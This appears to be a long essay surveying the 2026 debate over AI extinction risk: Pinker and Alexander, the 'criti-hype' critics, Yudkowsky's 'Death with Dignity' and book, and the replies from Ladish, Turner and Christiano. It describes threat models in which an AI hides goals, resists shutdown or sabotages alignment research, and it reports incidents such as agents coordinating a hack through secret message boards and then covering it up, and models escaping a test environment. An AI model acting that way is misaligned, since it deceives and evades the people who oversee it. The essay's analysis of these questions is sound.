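The psychologist Steven Pinker had been arguing against prophecies of technological doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that a constant "drumbeat of doom" gives people a reason to stop trying, because if civilization is finished anyway, nobody needs to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. *A detailed critique of one section*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

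This applies the French charge of despair to technology, but the survey supports it less than it seems to, because an association between two opinions can't show that expecting the end made anyone turn inward. People who already cared mainly about their own families may find it easier to believe that everything else is lost. The critique also disputes Pinker's claim that few writers on these risks think about the psychology. Its author had endorsed what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism, roughly the view that things can go well if people do what is needed.

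The AI researcher François Chollet has made a related complaint about people who stop planning their lives because of AI. This is different from giving up on politics, since a woman who stops paying into her pension because she expects the world to change beyond recognition may still write to her member of parliament every week. Whether she is foolish depends on whether her forecast is any good, so the complaint has little force against someone who accepts the forecast.

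Pinker's exchange with Scott Alexander was mostly about that prior question. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. On September 20 he said that Pinker had called people like him paranoid often enough, and challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called such debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a machine uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

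The first of the four arguments in Pinker's letter was about intelligence. He thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can know only what someone has learned about the world through observation and experiment.

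Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, he wrote, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. He also cited Pinker's record, recalling a 2022 discussion between them about why GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to overcome this, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered correctly, and by the autumn of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander added that these abilities improve together, and that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training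 in either.

Alexander is plainly right about the trend, and Pinker's predictions have turned out poorly. The other half of Pinker's objection is stronger. A machine far cleverer than any chemist may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, and rising test scores don't show how much that would slow it down. The part of Alexander's argument discussed here also establishes only that AI will become smarter than people. To conclude that it will cause human extinction, he also needs to claim that such a system would have aims that leave no room for humans and would be able to carry them out.

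Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He began by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, with its biological weapons and its drones hunting the last survivors. He pointed out that 2027, which *AI 2027* had given as the most likely year when it was published, was about six weeks away. But the killing in the passage he quotes takes place in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it.

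Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict on their quarrel, awarded Pinker the point for that reply. Pinker deserves some credit, because nobody can check how Alexander got from his reasons to his figure. But "preposterous" implies a probability close to zero, and Pinker needs to justify that estimate just as Alexander needs to justify his.

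Robbins noticed that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban. Pinker's complaint is therefore narrower than the word "unfounded" suggests. He accepts ordinary AI safety but objects to talk of the end of the world, which he thinks may be counterproductive. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport similarly objected to this language, calling it anti-humanist and "deranged". He explained that when Hubinger says AI could kill all humans, he means one particular kind of system and not AI in general, a distinction that Hubinger's short posts left most readers to infer.

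### The comparison with Paul Ehrlich

Critics had accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of fatalism well before Coxon resigned. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was that everyone on Earth would die. The same week, Pessimists Archive published *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?*, which compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who declared in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over. The world's population has since grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion, but the famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, because farming became about three times as efficient. The Pessimists Archive article describes both men as fatalists who tell people there is nothing to do but wait for death.

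It then describes what happened when people believed Ehrlich. India sterilized people by force and China adopted the one-child policy, with support from bodies such as the World Bank. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track the chips used for AI and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. The article also warns that slowing AI would kill patients whom new drugs might have saved.

These examples undermine the charge of fatalism. Governments that sterilize people by force are acting on a prophecy, and Yudkowsky, who asks for airstrikes, does not believe that people can only wait. If Ehrlich is the precedent, it supports a serious but almost opposite objection, that Yudkowsky's message could lead frightened governments to do something terrible to prevent a disaster that was never coming.

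The comparison is also meant to show that Yudkowsky is wrong, but it supports that claim less well. Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust confident prophets as a class, but it has no bearing on how AI systems behave. The article's technical case was that nobody was anywhere close to building a superhuman system, and that chess, Yudkowsky's favourite illustration, is a closed game that a computer can play against itself millions of times, whereas the world is not. One reader commented that this difference explains why computers mastered chess first but doesn't show that they will never master the rest. That reply has held up better than the article. Three and a half years later, Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summed up the change since 2024 as a move from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

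Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years the world has to go on existing before a prophet admits that his reasons were wrong. Yudkowsky can reply that his forecast depends on someone building superhuman AI, so uneventful years before then don't disprove it. The reply is fair, but it means that his critics can't refute him by waiting, and that he can't name a date by which he will be proved right.

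### Doom as a sales pitch

The other camp rejects Pinker's optimism. Its members think AI is already doing a great deal of damage and that talk of extinction helps the companies responsible. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argued in the spring of 2026 that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. Richard Seymour made the fullest version of the case eight days after Coxon's thread, in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine.

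Seymour asks why an industry would announce that its product might wipe out its customers, since it seems to gain nothing by doing so. He explains this with "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a technology will overthrow society accepts and repeats the seller's claim about its power. On this reasoning, a machine that could destroy everyone must also be worth a huge share of the world's money.

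He then sets out the theory of how AI would kill people, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine can become more capable without acquiring good aims. It may pick up a goal in training that nobody intended, such as not being switched off. It would then have a reason to hide that goal until it was strong enough to act, and meanwhile to gather resources and stop anyone from changing its goals.

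Seymour's main objection is to the word "goal". He argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs whenever someone uses it, with no inner life and nothing that actively persists between uses. In his view, researchers who say that it wants something are adopting what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had aims because the description predicts its behaviour. He accepts this as shorthand but says that Bostrom's theory turns a regularity noticed by observers into a force inside the machine that can produce further goals. He argues that criti-hype depends on this confusion of a description with a cause.

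Seymour's whole case that the fear is a fantasy rests on the claim that AI systems have no purposes, and this is the weakest step in his essay. A thermostat turns the boiler on without wanting anything. If a system reliably acts to avoid being switched off, the people trying to switch it off have the same problem whether or not it has an inner life. According to Futrelle, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had planned the Hugging Face hack together and then tried to cover it up. The agents used secret message boards that they had built for themselves, and the tens of thousands of messages they left there gave them a shared record that outlasted any single run. This doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone, but it shows long chains of purposeful behaviour in systems that Seymour argues have no purposes.

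Unlike people who call the affair a stunt, Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. This raises the question of why sincere people would keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. He answers that "The risk is the justification", because if conscientious people don't build it with proper constraints, worse people will build it without them. By this reasoning, the greater the danger, the more reason a conscientious company has to hurry. He points out that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

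People who take extinction seriously have confirmed this part of his account. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a "plan C" that Alexander wants to keep open. Under it, the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin admires Alexander but thinks this plan amounts to the cruder nationalist slogan that America must win. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same complaint. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted on LessWrong as So8res (2026), he says that the heads of AI companies admit a sizable chance of destroying humanity and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than the others. He isn't sure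 what they ought to do, but thinks that anyone who takes on such a job must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

So the argument works against people who build AI while warning about it, but not against Soares, who has spent years asking them to stop, or campaigners such as PauseAI. Seymour treats all doom talk as the same, but the warning that AI may kill us benefits different people when it is used to seek funding than when it is used to call for a halt.

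### Distraction, framing and the French versions

By the middle of September Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) says that guessing whether they are sincere is a waste of time, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way. This talk came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms. She adds that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from spending on AI safety as well.

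Her version assumes less than Seymour's because it needs no theory of machine goals. It does assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from data centres, which she infers mainly from the timing. But the timing also fits Lichtenberg's view that anger about data centres made people listen to Coxon. If so, the two worries reinforce each other. Lennard also mentions that AI shares fell during that week of warnings, which would be odd if the warnings were a sales pitch.

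Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that the AI companies themselves are distracted. An OpenAI agent had broken into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme. Korman sees this as an ordinary security failure, and argues that laboratories preoccupied with a coming machine god are making such failures worse. Unlike Lennard's claim about the public, Korman's concerns a few organizations and could be tested by examining how they spend their time and money.

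The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in whose views are heard. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he finds it strange that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble and that so few journalists asked where his ideas came from. In his view, they assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Ball blames a myth, which he thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated, that very clever men are inventing things no one else can understand. He argues that this myth, combined with the belief that technical progress is a kind of natural law, leaves the public with nothing to do except be frightened. He says his counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

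Cravatte had said much the same about the verb *s'effondrer*, which makes destruction sound like something that happens by itself. In both debates the objection is strong when a speaker leaves out the people responsible. It is weak against Coxon, who named two companies, accused them of choosing to race, and told their researchers that they could refuse. Ball's point about expertise is stronger, because training language models gives someone no special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one.

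French writers have made the charge of salesmanship more bluntly. The subtitle of the journalist Thibault Prévost's 2024 book *Les prophètes de l'IA* is about why Silicon Valley sells us the apocalypse, and the journalist Clément Pouré has made a similar argument. In an article for Blast, Benoit calls the vagueness of "existential risk" deliberate. Neither Seymour nor Lennard makes this claim about intention, which needs evidence of what executives were thinking when they chose their words.

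### Replies to the charge of hype

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander disputes the claim about intention. He describes supposed plots to make the companies' product sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, and to persuade governments that only a few well-connected firms can be trusted with AI. He thinks all of these stories are false.

His first reason is that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues reached 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, became an activist without belonging to a major AI company. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI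 company, says he isn't worried.

Alexander's second reason is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking about an arms race between companies and hoping to make them cooperate. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same point to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that the warnings are a publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

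These facts refute the idea that companies invented the danger to sell software, but they are much weaker evidence against the arguments of Seymour and Lennard. An opinion that Amodei formed sincerely in 2013 can still help him raise money in 2026, and his long-standing fear of a careless rival is what Seymour says drives the race. Alexander also argues that the plots would be incredibly dumb if they were real, but companies can profit from the warnings without having planned to.

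Some of the sharpest answers to the charge of hype came from the left, where the charge is most popular. Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since a person who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more behind the wall. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and felt that it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also doubted that the world would get another warning as clear. Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

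Jacobin published a reply the day after Seymour's essay. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips accepts that companies exaggerate but denies that this makes the danger imaginary. Phillips wants both organized labour and state regulation to put pressure on the industry, and objects to left-wingers who mock whistleblowers as tech bros. Garrison Lovely had taken a similar position in the same magazine on the day Coxon resigned. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) counts extreme labour-market disruption among the existential risks of AI and argues that managing these risks means challenging the companies' concentrated power. In France, the outlet Contre Attaque has also treated the risk of extinction as a reason for public control.

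These writers hold roughly the position that Daniel Tanuro held in the French debate. He thought the ecological catastrophe was real and concluded that energy should be in public hands. They complicate the claim that fear of extinction takes the politics out of AI, since for them it raises the question of who owns the machines and who may stop them, but they don't show that most frightened people reason this way. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) claims the reverse, that the hyped threat steers both protest and regulation toward the wrong targets. A law written only to prevent a machine uprising could indeed leave pollution and surveillance untouched, but one would have to read the laws to know whether legislators write them that way.

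### How the critics contradict one another

Pessimists Archive fears that doomers will stifle the AI industry, while Seymour thinks their warnings advertise it. These can't both be the main effect of the same warnings. Coxon's thread hurts Anthropic if it helps Sanders pass a pause, but benefits the company if it convinces investors that Anthropic holds the most powerful technology in history.

Part of the conflict arises because the warnings come from different people and reach different audiences. An investor and a senator can draw opposite conclusions from the same post. Companies also have different interests, so a warning cannot serve a single industry position. A rule that only a few rich laboratories could satisfy might suit Anthropic and ruin a smaller competitor, while Jensen Huang, who sells chips to all of them, has dismissed the fears.

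Some people make both charges anyway. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) describes a wave of attacks after Coxon's resignation that accused AI risk advocates of pushing a left-wing or globalist agenda and also of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were spreading much of this. If he is right, part of Big Tech was benefiting from the claim that doom warnings serve Big Tech. That would not refute Seymour, just as Anthropic's share sale does not refute Coxon.

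### Motive, effect and truth

An AI company that warns of catastrophe may have a financial motive, like a roofer who knocks after a storm and offers to fix a roof he says is about to fall in. That motive is a reason not to take the company's word for it, but the warning may still be true. Checking it requires an independent examination of the risk.

Motives matter in the AI debate for the same limited reason. Most people can't inspect an unreleased model, so they rely on testimony, which deserves more weight when the witness loses something by giving it. Coxon's abandoned shares and the worries of unpaid academics are therefore relevant, and Amodei's statements just before a share sale deserve less weight. Evidence that outsiders can examine, such as the report on the Hugging Face attack, should not be discounted in this way.

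Pinker's side also makes claims about motive. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that they shouldn't be trusted because they live unconventionally. Pinker denied attacking Alexander personally. Whoever first made these claims, they have the same weakness as the charge of salesmanship, because a man who lives unconventionally can still be right about machine learning.

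Other criticisms concern the effects of Coxon's thread, which may have made readers lose sleep, sent money to AI companies and led newspapers to drop stories about data centres. Researchers can investigate each effect without knowing what Coxon intended, and each could happen whether or not AI is going to kill anyone. Lichtenberg argues that the thread's 100 million views are no evidence of whether its warning is true. He suggests that it may have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, which spreads true and false warnings equally readily because people find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, and so repeat it.

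If Forlini is right that vague warnings produce only anxiety, someone who believes the danger is real has a strong reason to be specific, but no reason to stop believing it. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a conservative commentary, separates whether a warning is true from how it is used better than many longer essays do. It calls the Coxon affair "an op" but says the concerns still deserve to be taken seriously.

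## What AI risk advocates believe, from serious risk to near-certain doom

The word "doomer" covers both Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and still works at Anthropic. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of doom if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods, and he wants governments to ban it worldwide. Most people who work on AI safety are closer to Hubinger, and they have written some of the most detailed criticism of the view that doom is nearly certain.

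### How likely they think a catastrophe is

During the Coxon affair, Axios gathered estimates from some of the best-known people in the field. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

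Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that fit what people want. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he published his estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within one year and 15% within three. His main worry is that companies will soon automate AI research, perhaps in several months or several years. Each improvement would then yield more and better automated researchers, which would find the next one faster. If this loop is strong enough, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the whole period since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He added that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

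| Who | Figure | What the figure is about |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Christiano | 4%, then 15% | Irreversible loss of control within one year, then within three |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Alexander | 20% | The first AIs that could eliminate humanity want to |
| Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods |

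These people are answering different questions. Christiano counts a permanent loss of control even if most people survive it, while Hubinger counts only extinction, so Christiano's 15% doesn't show that he is the more worried of the two. Hinton's figure has no deadline. Wording seems to matter even when the question stays nearly the same. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI, the typical answer was 10%, although one route to disaster can't be more likely than all the routes together.

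Scott Alexander explains his estimate in more detail than most. His range runs from one in five to one in three, and *My AI Opinions* (2026) shows how he arrives at the lower end. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies cared about safety only as much as ordinary business incentives require, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity. He lowers this to 20% because companies do more than that. If humanity survives, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently ruins its prospects, such as a dictatorship that controls the AI. The combined risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%.

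Alexander's hope depends on which abilities AI develops first. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to solve alignment, because a company could run millions of copies of it to do the equivalent of centuries of work. If such an AI arrives before one that can overpower humanity, it could solve the problem in time. Alexander worries that it might sabotage the research, but he points out that a misaligned AI would also need to solve alignment to make its successor share its aims. It would have to do good research in secret while giving its makers fake results, and they might catch it.

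The drop from 50% to 20% reflects how much Alexander thinks people's efforts have already achieved. A reader can dispute both numbers, as Pinker does, but they imply that what people do matters, which is the opposite of fatalism.

### What they want companies and governments to do

People inside the AI companies mostly ask for a slower pace. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counts more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September Pachocki again described the growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

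Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily, but also favours binding rules that might hold all of them to a more careful pace. Such rules could address a problem that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, described when he wrote in support of Coxon. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, although they have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that OpenAI itself began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, just over a week before Pachocki's post.

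Christiano asks AI companies to slow down when necessary, share evidence about the dangers and agree on common safety standards. He thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, but that companies can do a lot before then. He joined OpenAI's safety committee hoping to move the company in that direction. A fellow researcher was so disappointed by this that they resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's views are influential. The researcher argued that ties to OpenAI had already led safety researchers, including Christiano and themselves, to behave with low integrity.

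Others want to rule out the most dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, wants an international halt, but for most of its history it did technical research on alignment. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research from then on. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had announced what sounded like a different plan.

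### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was unattainable, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

At the end of Yudkowsky's post, an imaginary reader asks whether all this is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. A commenter later explained, with the approval of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, says he had heard Yudkowsky make essentially all the same points on other days of the year.

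Yudkowsky was trying to solve a problem of motivation. When a person thinks the situation is this bad, he wrote, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", and it is hard to make an effort for that. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement by a sympathetic reader, describes how people who care about humanity's survival but see no decent chance of securing it often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

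Yudkowsky's remedy was to measure success in units of dignity, which he defines as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The second improvement is more than a hundred times larger in percentage points, so somebody who starts at 0.1% may feel that her work achieves nothing, even though she has achieved just as much in bits. Ten projects that each added one bit would turn a chance of one in a thousand into a roughly even one.

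Yudkowsky anticipated that readers would do this sum. He agreed that enough dignity would in principle mean survival, but told them not to get their hopes up because he expected further bad news to cancel the gains.

The unit makes little difference to which project someone should choose, because a project that is sure to raise the odds more than another also raises the probability more. The unit mainly changes how the work feels to the person doing it, by giving her a goal she can realistically achieve.

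When another imaginary reader in the post asks whether dignity means accepting certain death instead of fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky calls the idea ridiculous, because giving up would not improve the odds. He did say that he had burned himself out while survival still looked about as likely as not, and that he was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. By the definitions used for the French debate, he was nearly certain of the outcome but only slightly resigned.

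Yudkowsky devotes much of the post to warning against desperate acts. A person who believes that humanity is doomed may decide to act as if her long-shot plan will work, since everyone dies anyway if it doesn't. He thinks she will then meet another obstacle and assume that away too. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He adds that such schemes usually do harm and draw resources away from serious work. He also rules out lying to keep people calm or to raise money, and compares anyone who would abandon ethics for a grand plan to a film villain whose scheme the audience can see will fail.

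Critics of AI doom most often overlook this part of the post. They worry that people who expect the end of the world will do something terrible to prevent it, and Yudkowsky shared the worry. If his advice works, it makes a believer less dangerous, because she no longer tells herself that anything is justified if it might save everyone. But it works only on people who accept both parts of the message. Yudkowsky had his imaginary reader ask what would happen if people believed him about the hopelessness and ignored the rest. He answered that he had tried for a while not to alarm people and it hadn't helped.

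### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that everyone will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by saying that companies grow an AI rather than craft it. Engineers don't write down what a language model should do in each situation. They start with a vast set of numbers that produce gibberish, show the system some text, and measure how badly it predicts the next word. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and the engineers repeat this an enormous number of times. Later they train the system to succeed at tasks, such as fixing a program, by strengthening whatever led to success. The engineers understand the procedure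 but can't read the resulting numbers well enough to know why the system does what it does.

They also argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks produces something that behaves as if it wants things. A system that gives up at the first obstacle solves fewer problems than one that looks for a way round, so training favours persistence. Their argument, like that of Seymour's critics, doesn't depend on the machine having an inner life.

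They then argue that it will want something other than what its makers intended, and their main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet, energy-rich food helped them do so when such food was scarce. People now make ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from observing early humans, and sweeteners that taste of sugar but provide no energy. The taste served its purpose only in the conditions that produced it. In the same way, an AI could pick up aims that lead to good behaviour in training, and pursue them very differently once it has more power and options.

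Most such aims would leave no room for people. Whatever the AI wants, it could get more of it with more energy and material, and humans use both. Humans might also try to switch it off or build a rival. They would die as a side effect, even if the AI didn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose such a conflict against something that thinks much faster and can copy itself. They tell a long story about an AI called Sable to show one way it could happen, but their argument doesn't depend on it happening that way.

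Finally, engineers would have only one chance. They can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system that could. If they fail on that system, nobody will be left to correct them.

Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. The description of training is uncontroversial, and the summer's hacking incidents have added support for the claim about persistence since the book came out. The step from unintended aims to extinction is weaker. Human aims still partly match what evolution selected for, since most people love their children. An AI whose aims matched its makers' to a similar degree might leave people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires the mismatch to be so large, or the AI to pursue its other aims so thoroughly, that the partial match saves no one, and the ice cream example doesn't show that.

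*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence, which people can decide not to do. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a country gains nothing by being first to have one, and little by abstaining while others carry on. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2022 as a reason for hopelessness, writing that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later. In the book, the same reasoning supports an international halt, because only an agreement that binds everyone would stop the remaining developers.

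Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts the most advanced computer chips in places where inspectors can monitor them. As a cautious limit, they suggest forbidding anyone to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient training methods, which would let people do the same dangerous work with fewer chips. As a last resort, they say, governments should be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

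That last demand, which Yudkowsky had already made in *Time*, can seem to contradict his advice against desperate acts. He argues that a state enforcing a published treaty uses force in a way others can foresee and avoid, whereas a private person who attacks a laboratory is relying on the kind of scheme he warned against. The distinction is sound in principle, but it offers little reassurance if a nuclear power refuses to sign and reacts badly to the threat.

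### Accepting the odds and rejecting the attitude

Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist who works on AI risk, answered the "Death with Dignity" post within days. He granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very probably doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but he objected to the slogan. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He found the phrase demotivating because it made him think of someone peaceful who has stopped fighting.

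Tanuro had made much the same objection to the collapsologists' comparison of humanity to an incurable patient. Both images suggested something more passive than the writers who used them meant.

Ladish used an analogy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards would still let her win, called outs, and play as though she will draw one, than to try to limit her losses, which by then almost always fails. Ladish said that his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed, so he was not disputing Yudkowsky's view of the odds. He thought hope was a useful motive that people could keep while facing terrible odds. He had spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing.

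Readers of his post pointed out that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. Someone who wrongly believes she has found the only out may take a reckless risk for it and ruin chances she never noticed. One reader thought the post would do most people good but worried that even a few misguided people could outweigh many helpful ones, because causing great damage is much easier than solving the problem. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, but it offers little reassurance because the attack killed more than a dozen people.

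Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, also assumed for the sake of argument that doom was very likely. He compared Yudkowsky's advice to telling a man whose mother is starving in a locked vault that he probably won't open the door in time, so he should look for dignified plans and not expect to get her out. Turner would rather look for plans that get her out. He thinks he is more likely to find a good plan this way, and that he can still remember how unlikely he is to succeed. He quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky warned that people who only want to "try their best" easily convince themselves they have done so, and he thought that attitude was healthier than Yudkowsky's new one.

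Turner cheerfully advised people to train new researchers, found better institutions, make friends and get stronger. He reasoned that good plans for a world that is probably doomed are much like good plans for a hopeful one. If he is right, p(doom) should affect how people spend their days less than either side implies. But this applies more to a student deciding whether to learn machine learning than to a government deciding whether to close its AI laboratories.

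Turner and Ladish both argue about psychology without disputing the forecast. Both say they are describing what works for them, and Ladish adds that other people may be different. Finding out which attitude helps most people would require evidence from more than a few unusually committed researchers.

### Disputing the confidence

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. Christiano replied with his own list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Most people would call him a doomer based on its first part alone. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humans, that this might look like a sudden coup, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. He also agreed that when things look doomed, people should maximize the log odds rather than assume there is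 hope.

Christiano disagreed about how much researchers could learn before it was too late. He accepted that they must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but thought they could learn from experiments before it. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that weaker systems would be doing impressive research, including on alignment, before any system could destroy humanity with some exotic technology. He doubted that an AI could hide its abilities during training and wait, because training rewards systems for doing impressive things and would weed out those that held back. He also thought that checking a proposed solution is usually much easier than finding one, so people could use research by AIs cleverer than themselves.

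Christiano thought evolution was a weak analogy for training because nobody was steering evolution, and he preferred the analogy of animal breeding. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and obedience, he wrote, people would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human ability. Such breeding might eventually fail, but perhaps only far beyond that range. He wrote this three years before the book, and it remains a good objection to the book's main illustration.

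He summed up his complaint by saying that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He also said that if twenty years of experience had really given Yudkowsky better intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict the near future better than other people, and he offered to make competing predictions.

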